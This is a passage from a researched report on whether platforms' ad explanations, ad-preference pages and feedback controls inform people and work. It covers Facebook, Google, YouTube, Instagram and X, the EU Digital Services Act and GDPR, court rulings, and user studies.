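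Burgess and colleagues also question whether Meta's explanations describe how it now chooses ads. They studied Facebook ads recorded by a browser extension that 1,817 Australians had installed. In 40% of nearly 790,000 ad views, the only reasons given were age, gender and location. When the researchers separately checked their own feeds, one saw an ad for a performing arts centre in Brisbane, with the explanation that the centre wanted to reach adults in Australia. They consider it implausible that Meta would show such an ad indiscriminately to adults across the country. Either the centre had used narrower criteria that Meta did not display, or it had set broad limits and left Meta's model to find likely customers.

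Burgess and colleagues suspect that advertisers increasingly let the model choose who sees their ads. If so, an explanation that lists only the advertiser's criteria can be accurate and still omit most of what determined who saw the ad. But the researchers did not buy ads, so they could not compare the explanations with the true criteria. They also collected their data by February 2023, the month Meta revised its explanations.

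Finding patterns requires combining many people's explanations, and Meta makes this difficult. Angus, Burgess and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring Facebook's "Why Am I Seeing This Ad" Feature* that Meta publishes the content of ads in a public library but explains their targeting only to the individuals who see them. Combining data from volunteers can recover some of the missing information. In the thesis *Auditing, Measuring, and Bringing Transparency to Social Media Advertising Ecosystems*, Andreou (2019) inferred the criteria behind test ads from what the volunteers who received the same ad had in common. The method correctly identified up to 44% of the combinations of criteria and tended to do better on combinations that fewer Facebook users matched.

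### The case for short explanations

Short explanations have advantages, because an advertiser may use a dozen criteria and someone who is only curious about an ad may not want to read them all. Andreou and colleagues accept that incomplete explanations are "not inherently bad" and that people may prefer them. They add that the right length depends on the purpose, since a regulator checking for discrimination might need every criterion. Burgess and colleagues also concede that complete information could confuse people more than help them.

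Complete explanations could also reveal too much. Competitors could collect them to learn how an advertiser finds its customers, and a platform may consider its inference methods a trade secret. People could game a system they fully understood, for instance by visiting a shop's website only to trigger its discount ads. When a learned model chooses the audience, a readable list of reasons may not exist. Cai and colleagues report that chaining several models together was one of the difficulties they faced at Meta.

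These are good arguments for giving one reason instead of ten, but they don't justify giving the most common one. Andreou and colleagues suggest that a short explanation could give the rarest or most sensitive attribute instead. Dana would have learned far more from "Alcoholics Anonymous" than from "Facebook", and it would have fit in the same space. A rule that favoured rare attributes would also be harder to exploit. A casino that required both interests could hide "Alcoholics Anonymous" only by also requiring an even rarer attribute, which would shrink its audience. The main drawback is that Dana might not want those words on a screen that other people can see.

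Facebook may have chosen the rule to avoid this kind of embarrassment. It may also have wanted to hide sensitive targeting, or an engineer may have picked the largest audience as a convenient default. All three motives would produce the same explanations, so researchers could not tell them apart by buying more test ads. They would need evidence from inside the company, such as design documents or testimony. The closest evidence in this study is the representative's statement about data brokers, which confirms that Facebook deliberately left their attributes off the preference page but does not show that it meant to deceive anyone.

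## Did legal duties to explain improve the explanations?

When Andreou and colleagues tested Facebook's explanations, no EU law required platforms to give reasons for each ad. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since 17 February 2024, now does. A later audit of four platforms subject to the law found that explanations were detailed on Facebook and Instagram but vague on YouTube, where some also seemed to leave out the real reason an ad was shown.

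### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 15 lets people obtain the personal data an organisation holds about them, and Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected. People must request access or correction, so neither article obliges a platform to build a preference page.

The DSA deals more directly with what people see on screen. Article 26 requires platforms to give "meaningful information" about the main parameters that determined who sees an ad, and people must be able to reach it directly from the ad. It also bans ads that rely on profiling with sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems, but lets them do so in their terms and conditions instead of beside each post. Very large platforms must also offer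 at least one recommendation option that doesn't use profiling, according to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, discusses both laws in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). Under the GDPR, a company must inform people when it obtains their data, while an ad explanation may come after the company has already used the data. The guidelines also advise platforms to stop collecting data to profile someone while that person uses the option without profiling, so merely hiding the results of profiling would not be enough.

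### Do inferences count as personal data?

These rights would not help Dana much if "Pets" were only the platform's opinion and not data about Dana. California's attorney general concluded in *Opinion No. 20-303* that a consumer's right to know extends to inferences a business generates internally (Bonta and Lee, 2022). According to the law firm WilmerHale (2022), this applies when the business derives the inference from personal information and uses it to create a profile of the consumer. "Pets" would probably meet both conditions. But the business does not have to reveal trade secrets about how it makes its inferences (Loeb & Loeb, 2022), so Dana could learn that the platform had inferred an interest in pets without learning how. An attorney general's opinion also does not bind the courts.

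In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. Personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, so it very likely includes inferred interests. Correcting them is harder, because the court also said that accuracy depends on why an organisation collected the data. A platform could argue that "Pets" accurately records what Dana browsed, even though Dana has no pets.

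The same court set a demanding standard for explanations in February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer could understand which data it had used and how. Handing over an algorithm would not be enough. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could help. In Dana's case, that could mean explaining that the dog-food ad would have appeared even without "Pets", because the brand had uploaded Dana's email address.

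According to a commentary on Mondaq, the ruling also meant that if the profile Dun & Bradstreet had actually used differed from the one it gave the customer, it had to explain how it reached the one it used. The company could not refuse simply by citing trade secrets. It would have to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

This ruling concerns automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it probably doesn't cover most ads. The EDPB does not rule out treating a recommender system's choice of content as such a decision, particularly when the consequences are serious. A person who was never shown certain job offers on a platform would have a stronger case than Dana has over dog food ads.

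### Explanations on four platforms

Benzaamia and colleagues used 48,511 explanations that Who Targets Me, a browser extension for auditing online ads, had collected from volunteers in Germany. Of these, 38,011 came from Facebook and dated from September 2017 to March 2025. The other 10,500 were random samples of 3,500 each from Instagram, YouTube and X, dating from September 2024 to March 2025. The researchers also drew a Facebook sample of the same size from those months to compare all four platforms.

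The researchers derived four criteria from the DSA. An explanation should be granular, giving values such as "aged 18–24" and not just "your age". It should make clear whether the advertiser or the platform chose the criteria for showing the ad, and it should disclose where the data came from. It should also be accurate, which the researchers define as giving all the reasons that contributed to the ad's delivery and no others, so accuracy here combines faithfulness and completeness.

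For the first three criteria, the researchers searched the explanations for characteristic phrases, such as "the advertiser chose". They couldn't judge accuracy from wording alone, so they tested it separately, and only on YouTube. The table shows the wording results for three of the platforms.

| Share of explanation texts that | Instagram | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave specific values | 99.6% | 76.8% | 1.1% |
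| credited the advertiser | 56% | 88.6% | not reported |
| credited the platform's own systems | 33% | 0% | 11% |
| gave no data source | 28% | about 85% | about 85% |

On Facebook, 98.6% of the explanations were specific. The researchers could match only about half of them to a data source, and 84.3% of the matched explanations stated that source. On YouTube, 98.9% of the explanations were broad, with phrases like "Your activity", and 84% did not indicate who had chosen the criteria.

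Facebook and Instagram scored high partly because the test was easy. An explanation passes if it gives a value, so "adults in Germany" would count as precise although it describes tens of millions of people. Age, gender, location and similar details made up about two-thirds of the texts on Instagram and nearly nine-tenths on Facebook. Explanations that cite interests are more revealing. In those, Instagram always named the interest, X did so 71.4% of the time, and YouTube never did.

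Even the more detailed platforms disclosed little about uploaded contact lists. Instagram might tell Dana that an advertiser had uploaded a list containing Dana's information, but not whether the match used an email address or a phone number. All four platforms rarely mentioned data from outside their own services.

### The same ad with different reasons

To test accuracy, the researchers created four new YouTube profiles: one not logged in, one logged in with ad personalization off, one with personalization on but search history off, and one with both on. They ran the same 60 searches, such as "Rent a car", on each profile and recorded the ads and their explanations.

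Eleven ads appeared for all four profiles, with the same advertiser, campaign and web address. Only the profile with both settings on received "Search Terms" as a reason. The explanations for the other three listed only the time of day and general location.

Most likely, the searches triggered the ads every time and YouTube left this out for three of the profiles. If so, people who had chosen more privacy got less accurate explanations, and might wrongly conclude that their searches had played no part. But the researchers had not bought these ads, so they didn't know the advertisers' settings. A campaign could have targeted both certain searches and a general local audience, reaching some profiles through one and some through the other. Eleven ads are also too few to estimate how often this happens.

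### Public records of ads

Article 39 of the DSA requires very large platforms to keep a public, searchable record of their ads and the main criteria used to target them. Researchers and regulators could use it to look for patterns that no single explanation reveals.

To test Google's repository, Benzaamia and colleagues bought a YouTube campaign and targeted it only by location (France), which Google required them to specify. They left age, gender, interests and keywords unrestricted and let Google's system find the audience. The public record attributed location, demographic information and contextual signals to the advertiser.

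Google's model may have added the other two criteria, or the record may list them by default. Either way, the record was wrong, because the researchers placed the ad themselves and had not chosen those criteria. One campaign can't show how common the error is, but it matters for accountability. If Google's model had shown a job ad mostly to men, someone reading the record might have blamed the employer.

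The researchers also matched explanations to the public records of the same ads. Meta's record gave only age, gender and location, so it omitted every interest that people saw in their explanations. Google's omitted 46.5% of the targeting attributes in the explanations, though the researchers could reliably match only 189 ads. On X they matched 1,458 ads, and 28.9% of the attributes were missing from the record. For example, one person learned that an ad targeted people interested in data centers, while the record listed "laptop computers" and "desktop". X's record does not label its terms as interests, keywords or any other type, so the researchers sorted them by rules of thumb, and some of the apparent omissions may be sorting errors.

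### Facebook's explanations from 2017 to 2025

The Facebook data go back far enough to compare explanations before and after the DSA. From 2017 to 2019, explanations listed simple criteria with their values, such as an age range and a city, and attributed them to the advertiser. About 60% referred to information people had provided themselves, and 30% to their activity on Facebook.

From 2019 to 2022, Facebook added more kinds of reasons to its ad explanations, including video views, app use, education and employer. But phrases such as "based on activity such as liking pages or clicking on ads" made it harder to tell the advertiser's choices from Facebook's own, and the explanations became less specific about data sources.

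Between 2023 and 2025, Facebook divided its explanations into "Advertiser Choices" and "Your activity", which made it clearer who had chosen what. Benzaamia and colleagues report that Facebook also removed details such as employer and education and stopped specifying where the data came from.

The evidence that attribution became clearer is stronger than the evidence that explanations lost detail. The researchers' timeline includes education and employer fields up to 2025, and nearly all of Facebook's recent explanations passed their test for specific values. The extension also missed some periods when Facebook changed its interface. It stored Facebook's underlying data instead of the text on screen, so the researchers had to reconstruct the wording. They could not match every field.

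It is also unclear whether the DSA caused the redesign. Meta announced it after the EU had adopted the law but before the duties applied to Meta, and introduced it outside the EU too. Meta may have been preparing for the law, responding to years of criticism, or adapting its explanations to AI-mediated targeting. A comparison with a country without such a law over the same years would help separate these causes, but all the data came from Germany. The volunteers had also chosen to install an extension built mainly to study political ads, so they may not have seen a typical mix of ads.

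### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms under the DSA, fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that this was the first decision to find a platform in breach of the law. One of the three violations concerned X's ad repository, which the Commission found insufficiently transparent and hard to access. The others concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened the case almost two years earlier, on 18 December 2023, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur (2025).

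On the same day, the Commission accepted commitments from TikTok, which avoided a fine. TikTok promised to show each ad in full, update its repository within 24 hours, and provide advertisers' targeting criteria and totals for the people reached (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act*). The commitments bind TikTok for five years (MLex, *TikTok's commitments under DSA published in EU's Official Journal*, 2026).

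X's repairs have taken longer. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for better search, faster responses and more information about ads. The Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient a month earlier, partly because of weak audit measures. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X had six months to carry out the plan before submitting an independent audit. That deadline falls in January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the fine has improved the repository.

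Neither case settled whether the explanations people open from an ad are "meaningful". In July 2025, nine civil society groups filed a complaint about another part of Article 26, accusing X of breaking the ban on using sensitive data to target ads (CDT Europe, *Suspected Violations by 𝕏 of Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act*, 2025). The Commission's preliminary findings against Meta on 3 December 2026 concern scam ads and how Meta manages their risks (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

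*EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked for evidence to help it write more detailed technical guidelines for public ad repositories. The guidelines could require common labels or identifiers, which would make audits much easier.

### What the law left to the platforms

The DSA made ad explanations compulsory in the EU and let outsiders inspect some of the criteria. The fine on X gave platforms a financial reason to maintain their repositories. But the law does not specify how detailed an explanation must be, and YouTube's vague "Your activity" and Instagram's named topics both appeared under the same duty. Benzaamia and colleagues argue that the vaguer explanations may fall short of what Article 26 requires. A platform could reply that the article requires only the "main" parameters and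 that the explanation must also be concise.

That dispute is harder to settle when the advertiser chooses only a country and a model selects who sees the ad, because the model may use many signals with no obvious "main" one. The researchers' French campaign was such a case, and Google's public record did not mention the model.

Outside researchers still have to rely on test ads and volunteers, but the Austrian credit case allows regulators and courts to examine the disputed information themselves, even when a company calls it a trade secret. So far, that procedure applies to decisions like refusing someone a contract, not to ordinary ads.

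## How many people looked at their profiles and corrected them?

People can't correct a profile if they don't know the preference page exists, and in 2018 most American Facebook users did not know about Facebook's. When researchers took people through the page, most changed something, so satisfaction with their profiles cannot be the only reason few had done so before.

### Google's figures from 2009

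In December 2009, Nicole Wong, Google's deputy general counsel, told ClickZ that tens of thousands of people visited Google's preference page each week. For every visitor who opted out of interest-based ads, four edited their interests and ten did nothing, which means about 27% of these visitors edited their interests. Wong took this as a sign that many people would rather control targeting than opt out of it.

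Google cited the same ratio for at least a year, so it may have been repeating one early measurement. Whitten (2010), in *Testimony of Dr. Alma Whitten, Privacy Engineering Lead, Google Inc*, presented the ratio to a US Senate committee as preliminary data and concluded that people "become more comfortable with data collection and use" when Google is open about those practices. Google's director of privacy later gave the same ratio to a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

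The ratio covers only visitors to the page, who were a tiny share of the people who saw Google's ads. ClickZ calculated that "tens of thousands" could mean at most 99,000 visitors a week, of whom 26,400 would have edited their interests. Google did not tell ClickZ how many people its ads reached. If it was 100 million, about one person in 3,800 edited their interests in a given week. Even if no one edited twice, only 1.4% would have done so in a year.

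The visitors were also probably more curious than most people about ads or their data, since most arrived by clicking a link on an ad or through Google's account dashboard. The ten who did nothing may have been satisfied, but they may have been confused or found nothing listed. The ratio also leaves out people who opted out elsewhere. Some of the people most opposed to targeting may have instead used a page from the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group, that let them opt out of Google and other ad networks together.

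Google and Meta do not appear to have published similar figures for their current pages. Caravaca and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the number of people who manage their ad preferences is "negligible", but they based this on their own experience, not usage data.

### What people said in 2018

Surveys can include people who never visited the page. In the first half of 2018, Bashir and colleagues asked 220 participants about Google's and Facebook's ad-preference pages. Depending on the page and the country, 48–68% did not know of the page, and 72–91% either did not know of it or had never visited it. 17% of the Americans and none of the Pakistani students said they had edited their interests.

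These figures imply that no more than 28% of the Americans had visited either page, so at least six in ten of those who had visited one said they had edited it. That is far more than the 27% of visitors in Google's figures. But Google's figures covered visitors over a short period, while Bashir and colleagues asked whether people had ever edited. People may also forget visits when they changed nothing.

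The best evidence on awareness comes from the Pew Research Center's *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin and Rainie, 2019), for which a nationally representative sample of 963 American Facebook users opened their own ad preferences page in September 2018 and answered questions about it. 74% said they had not known that Facebook kept such a list, and 12% said they had. Most of the others had no categories on their page, so Pew did not ask them. Among users with categories, 84% said they had not known about the list. Facebook spokesperson Joe Osborne responded that the company wanted people to understand its ad settings, according to Next TV's *Survey*.

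More people said they had edited their interests in Bashir and colleagues' American group (17%) than knew about the list in Pew's sample (12%). The surveys asked different questions, but the more likely reason is that Bashir and colleagues' American participants, who came from the paid-research site Prolific, knew more about online advertising than most people. About half of them said they had opted out of some form of it. The 17% is therefore probably too high for American Facebook users in general.

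### Checking the settings themselves

Both surveys relied on what people remembered. Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, looked at people's actual settings. In the summer of 2019 they met 36 people from two areas of the American Midwest, had them log in to their Facebook accounts, and compared their settings with Facebook's defaults. If a setting differed from the default, the person had probably changed it.

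About half of the 35 people who completed this part had changed something in their ad preferences. Some had only blocked an advertiser, which they could do from the news feed without visiting the page. About 35% had changed something available only on the page.

That is twice the share of Americans who told Bashir and colleagues they had edited their interests, although Hsu and colleagues counted changes to any setting on the page and had a small, fairly young sample. Forgetting may also explain part of the gap. One participant said they refused to unfollow anyone on Facebook, then found several people on their unfollow list. Another had unfollowed their mother and did not know why. If people forget changes to their ad settings as easily, surveys will underestimate how many have edited them. But stored settings don't record visits on which people changed nothing.

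Hsu and colleagues then guided each person through Facebook's feed settings and asked whether they wanted to change any. About 80% changed at least one ad preference, and 57% removed at least one listed interest, mainly because it did not match their real interests. These rates are probably much higher than in everyday use, since participants did not have to find the page themselves and may have felt the researcher expected changes.

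### Is the page too hard to find?

Many people never looked for these controls because they didn't think the controls existed. In an online survey, Hsu and colleagues gave 75 people a list of 24 real Facebook settings and 11 invented ones and asked which existed. About half did no better than chance, and many did not believe the settings for personalized ads were real. When the researchers asked people in the in-person study to find the setting that stopped Facebook from using their profile information for ads, nine chose the wrong one. One person refused to look, reasoning that Facebook made its money from ads and would never allow it.

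*Identifying User Needs for Advertising Controls on Facebook* (Habib, Pearman and colleagues, 2022) combined an online survey with a remote usability study. It found that Facebook's controls met some of people's needs, but that people struggled to find the page containing most of the controls, which was separate from the feed where they saw the ads. In an earlier laboratory study, *It's a scavenger hunt* (2020), 24 people also had trouble finding and using the privacy choices on nine websites, including opt-outs from targeted ads.

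In *Less is Not More* (2023), Im, Wang and colleagues tested a remedy based on the 2022 recommendations. They built a browser extension that added new ad controls to Facebook, and randomly assigned 110 Americans to one of five designs. One was Facebook's own. Each of the other four had either a button on every ad or a panel at the top of the feed, which linked either to general settings pages or directly to particular controls. The researchers asked everyone to find three controls and logged their clicks.

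The hardest task was to find an advertiser that had used an uploaded contact list to reach the participant. With Facebook's own design, 22.7% of participants (five people) found the right control, compared with 63.6% (14 people) when direct links were at the top of the feed. Each group had only about 22 people, so the true effect could be considerably larger or smaller. Direct links also helped people find the controls for the other two tasks, and participants rated these links no harder to use than links to general pages.

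The experiment measured whether people who were paid $15 to take part could find a control when a researcher asked them to. It did not measure how many people would look for one without being asked, or how many would change anything. In early tests, participants scrolled down the feed so quickly that many missed the new controls, and the researchers had to make the buttons blue and ask people to look at two ads first. Some people who found the right setting still did not understand what it did. Better placement would probably increase use, but the study can't show by how much.

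Google's experience suggests that placement only partly explains why so few people visit these pages. In 2009 Google linked its ad-preference page from the ads themselves, much as Im and colleagues later did with Facebook's controls, and the page still had fewer than 100,000 visitors a week.

### Sixteen minutes of deleting

Editing a long list also takes time. *Facebook's Advertising Platform* (2018) pointed out that people had to remove their interests one by one to opt out of ads based on them, and active users could have hundreds. The median Facebook list in Caravaca and colleagues' audit had 317 entries. At three seconds each, checking them would take about 16 minutes. Google's median list of 43 would take about two minutes.

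Dana would also have to keep checking the list. Reitinger and colleagues found that the median person's Google page gained new entries in one week equal to about a third of the original list. If Facebook's list grew at the same rate, which no one has shown, Dana would have about 100 new entries to check each week, which would take another five minutes.

Some evidence suggests that long pages discourage changes. During Hsu and colleagues' study, Facebook was replacing its notification settings with a version that had more options. All 13 people who saw the old page changed something, compared with about 20% of those who saw the new one. The researchers suggest that people looked less carefully at each setting when there were more of them. But the new page also differed in other ways, and notification settings are not the same as a list of interests.

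Other evidence suggests that the length of the list matters less than one might expect. Bashir and colleagues appear to report that 17% of Americans edited their profiles on both Google and Facebook, even though Facebook's lists were about 12 times as long. Caravaca and colleagues' participants typically rated more interests than they had to, without showing signs of fatigue, though they were paid and used a page designed to make rating easy. People can get through a long list if they have a reason to, but most users would only get slightly more relevant ads for doing so.

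### Harmless errors and invisible results

A wrong interest usually does a person very little harm. If "Pets" is on Dana's list by mistake, Dana may see a few dog-food ads and scroll past them. Participants in Hsu and colleagues' study who left a setting alone most often did so because it did not bother them or they had no preference.

People may also judge the list as a whole and overlook individual mistakes. In Pew's survey, 59% said their categories described them at least somewhat accurately, and 27% said they did not. Ratings were much lower when researchers asked about one interest at a time. But Pew's participants may have been judging a shorter list. Only a third of them reported more than 20 categories, while Facebook's lists in Bashir and colleagues' study averaged 524 interests the same year. Pew probably directed people to a different part of the page.

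Another possible reason is that people cannot see their edits working. Eight of Hsu and colleagues' participants thought that removing interests or advertisers, or turning off personalization, would reduce the number of ads on Facebook. These changes do not reduce the number of ads, so anyone who made them for that reason might conclude that the controls were broken. Another participant said, "I bet that I would still somehow get targeted ads", even with personalization off.

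This explanation is plausible but has the least evidence behind it. None of these studies showed some people how their edits changed their ads and then checked whether they edited more often than others over the following months, which would be a good test.

### Did most people simply not care?

Google's own figures are some of the best evidence that most visitors didn't correct their profiles. Two-thirds of them changed nothing on the page. Many of Hsu and colleagues' participants were similarly indifferent to particular settings, even when a researcher took them to each one and asked whether they wanted to change it. A person could want an accurate profile and still sensibly decide that replacing some irrelevant ads with other ads isn't worth sixteen minutes.

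But people who don't want to edit a profile may still be unhappy with it. In Pew's survey, 51% of users were uncomfortable with Facebook making such a list, and 36% were comfortable. Even among those who thought the list was accurate, 48% were uncomfortable. It is easy to express discomfort in a survey, and being sent to the page may have prompted some of it. Still, people who object to being profiled have a good reason not to correct mistakes, because a more accurate profile would help Facebook target them.

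Those people might prefer to opt out or block ads. About 52% of the Americans in Bashir and colleagues' study said they had opted out of some form of online advertising, three times the share who had edited their interests. But Google had found that four times as many visitors to its page edited their interests as opted out. Half of the Pakistani students had the ad blocker AdBlock installed, though none had edited a profile. These results show that many people who never edited a profile were willing to do something about ads. They don't prove that those people objected to profiling, because people block ads for many reasons, including annoyance.

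In 2018, about 84% of American Facebook users with categories on their ad-preferences page did not know the list existed, so indifference cannot explain why they left it unchanged. If Facebook had treated every uncorrected interest as confirmed, most of those interests would have been ones the user had never read. A low editing rate also doesn't mean the entries were right, since Bashir and colleagues' participants were strongly interested in only 27% of theirs.

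## Did corrections change the ads and recommendations people got?

Whether corrections changed what people saw has depended on the control. In a 2024 study, marking a topic "See less" on Facebook did not significantly reduce ads about it, though the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. "Not interested" buttons on YouTube and TikTok removed more than 80% of the videos on an unwanted topic when simulated users pressed them repeatedly. For real YouTube users, pressing the same button prevented only about 11% of similar recommendations.

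### "See less" on Facebook

For *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova recruited 201 Facebook users through Prolific in early 2024 and assigned each person one ad topic, parenting or body weight control. Ads on these topics can distress people, for example after a stillbirth or an eating disorder. The 110 people in the parenting group lived with a child under ten, and the 91 in the weight group had dieted before and listed health and fitness as a hobby.

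Facebook said on its help page that people who chose "See less" for a topic "won't get as many ads" about it, and that advertisers could no longer target them based on an interest in it. Facebook also warned that some related ads might still appear.

Participants shared ads from their feeds in three rounds about a week apart, eight ads in the first round and seven in each of the others. At the start of the second round, the researchers asked a randomly chosen half of each group to mark their topic "See less". In the parenting group 46 people (42%) did so, and in the weight group 28 (31%) did. Some of those chosen may not have followed the instruction, which would make the comparison not fully random. The researchers then scored each of the 3,868 ads as unrelated to the person's topic (0), somewhat related (0.5) or directly related (1). The table shows the average scores as percentages.

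| Share of related ads | First round | Second round, just after "See less" | Third round, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting, control group | 13.0% | 12.3% | 19.1% |
| Parenting, "See less" | 16.3% | 10.8% | 13.9% |
| Body weight, control group | 2.9% | 12.0% | 16.1% |
| Body weight, "See less" | 3.8% | 6.0% | 11.4% |

By the last round, people who had used "See less" had a share of related ads 27–29% lower than the control group's, a difference of about a third of an ad in a batch of seven. The share of parenting ads fell by 2.4 percentage points among people who used "See less" and rose by 6.1 points among those who didn't. The share of weight ads rose in both groups, but by 7.6 points with "See less" and 13.2 points without it.

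Neither difference was statistically significant. The p-values were 0.229 for parenting and 0.129 for weight, above the researchers' threshold of 0.1. If "See less" did nothing, chance alone would produce differences at least this large in about 23% and 13% of such studies. Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective, but their results show only that they did not detect an effect. The data are very noisy because one ad out of seven changes a person's share by 14 percentage points. Either a control that did nothing or one that removed a quarter of the related ads could easily have produced these results.

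The researchers also caused some of the related ads. In the first round, 62 people in the parenting group and 79 in the weight group saw no ads on their topic, so the researchers asked them to visit advertisers' websites that carried Meta's tracking code, such as those of Pampers and WeightWatchers. These visits probably explain much of the rise in weight ads. Castleman and Korolova wanted to simulate people who keep visiting such sites, and they argue that the visits should not make the control less effective. But Meta did not promise that "See less" would stop the reminder ads that can follow a visit to an advertiser's site. Someone who avoids parenting websites after a stillbirth might get better results than these participants.

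The control may also have worked less well for people whose age and gender fit the topic. Among participants who marked parenting "See less", the share of parenting ads rose from 15.5% to 18.3% for women aged 25 to 45 and fell from 18.7% to 4.1% for everyone else. The difference had a p-value of 0.021, or 0.085 after adjusting for the number of tests. If it is real, Facebook's system may have kept using age and gender to choose parenting ads after people had rejected the topic. The researchers found no such difference for weight ads.

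### How a learned model finds an audience

Castleman and Korolova suspect that "See less" performed poorly because Facebook designed it for advertisers who choose their audience by interest. Advertisers can also leave that choice to an AI model.

Meta's Advantage+ audience tool now treats the interests an advertiser selects more like hints than strict limits. Mahon (2025), in *Marketing API*, announced that new campaigns set up through Meta's developer tools would use it by default if advertisers left settings such as age, gender and interests unchanged. According to Meta's *Advantage+ audience*, updated in June 2026, the tool must still respect limits on location, minimum age and language, and any lists of people to exclude. Jon Loomer, an advertising specialist, points out in *Meta No Longer Prioritizes Suggestions (Plus Manus AI and 4 Updates)* that Meta used to promise to prioritize people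 who matched an advertiser's suggestions. Meta now says it will show the ads to those people and to others "when it's likely to improve performance".

When Dana opens Facebook, the system first narrows tens of millions of ads to a few thousand, according to Meta (2024). Larger models then predict how valuable each remaining ad would be to Dana and to the advertiser, and these predictions determine which ads appear.

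The predictions rely heavily on behaviour. Meta (2025) describes GEM, a large model trained on what people do with both ads and ordinary posts. Its inputs include age, location and histories that can include thousands of clicks, views and other actions. Engineers use GEM to improve hundreds of smaller models, so what people do with video ads on Instagram can affect predictions about ads on Facebook. According to Meta (2026), GEM was the central model behind its ad recommendations by August 2026.

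The system also uses other people's behaviour. If people whose activity resembles Dana's have bought dog food, it may predict that Dana will buy it too, whatever Dana's preference page lists. Such predictions can skew an ad towards one demographic group even if the advertiser did not ask for that. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines this problem.

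Meta launched GEM in 2025, so it could not have affected the results from early 2024. But Advantage+ audience already existed, and Meta was giving advertisers less control over targeting by interest. In January 2024, Meta (2024) told developers that some campaigns, including those meant to get link clicks, would automatically use a feature that can show ads to people outside the advertiser's chosen interests, and advertisers could not opt out.

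The ad explanations in Castleman and Korolova's study are indirect evidence that a model was choosing much of the audience. The researchers looked at ads that are useful only to people nearby, such as those for local events and homes for sale. For 67% of these ads, the explanation gave only generic criteria, such as being an adult in the United States. The explanation mentioned an interest for another 17% and the person's activity for 16%. But Facebook may have left a narrower location out of the explanation, as with the Brisbane arts centre's ad in Burgess and colleagues' study.

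In the last round, most of the 222 ads related to people's assigned topics also had only generic explanations. So a parent who had marked "See less" and still saw a nappy ad usually couldn't have learned from the explanation what else to change.

### Deleting "Pets" from a score

A simplified example shows why removing an interest may change little. Suppose Facebook scores each ad and shows Dana the one with the highest score. An ad for running shoes scores 60. A dog-food ad scores 75: 30 points because Dana visited a pet shop's website, 20 because Dana watched dog videos, and 25 because people with similar activity bought dog food. The effect of deleting "Pets" depends on how the system uses that label.

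| Role of the "Pets" label | Dog-food score before | Dog-food score after | Ad Dana sees after deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advertiser requires it | 75 | Not eligible | Running shoes |
| It adds 10 points | 85 | 75 | Dog food |
| It only describes Dana's activity | 75 | 75 | Dog food |

If an advertiser shows an ad only to people with a certain label, deleting that label stops the ad. This may be why removing the dating interest reduced dating ads in Datta and colleagues' experiment on Google.

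If the label adds 10 points, deleting it lowers the dog-food ad's score, but Dana sees no immediate change because the ad still beats the one for running shoes. The dog-food ad would now lose to an ad that scored 80, so Dana might see slightly fewer dog-food ads over several weeks. A study that collected seven ads per person in each round could easily miss so small a reduction.

If the label is only a description the platform produced afterwards, deleting it changes only the page. The platform might even add "Pets" again, since the activity it was based on is still on record.

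Dana would do better to delete the activity. Without the shop visit and the dog videos, the score in the second row would fall from 85 to 35, and Dana would see the running shoes. Facebook could also identify pet ads and remove them after scoring, which would work in all three cases. Its promise to show fewer ads about a topic seems to require a filter like this, because blocking one targeting option would not be enough.

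Real models combine signals, many of which carry overlapping information, instead of adding up separate points in this way. A model that loses the "Pets" label may recover most of that information from Dana's videos and visits, so the true loss could be smaller than 10 points.

### Four buttons on YouTube

YouTube's recommendations also come from a learned model, but people can respond to individual videos as well as to topics on a settings page. In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky tested four of these responses for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Their 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos.

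In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly set what the button did for each participant. For most, the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback. For a placebo group it sent nothing, and another group did not see the button at all. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 6,147 people rejected at least one video, averaging about five each. Research assistants then judged whether YouTube's later recommendations were too similar to the rejected videos. People in the placebo group had also rejected videos, so comparing them with the people whose feedback was sent isolates the effect of the feedback.

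In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) tested the same four controls with simulated users in August 2022. Each simulated user watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics or criticism of religion, and then repeated one response 40 times. The researchers measured how much of the homepage the topic took up before and after. The controls ranked very differently in the two studies.

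| Control | Similar recommendations prevented, real users (Mozilla) | Change in topic's share of homepage, simulated users (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | −49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | −77% |
| Dislike | 12% | −45% |
| Not interested | 11% | −88% |

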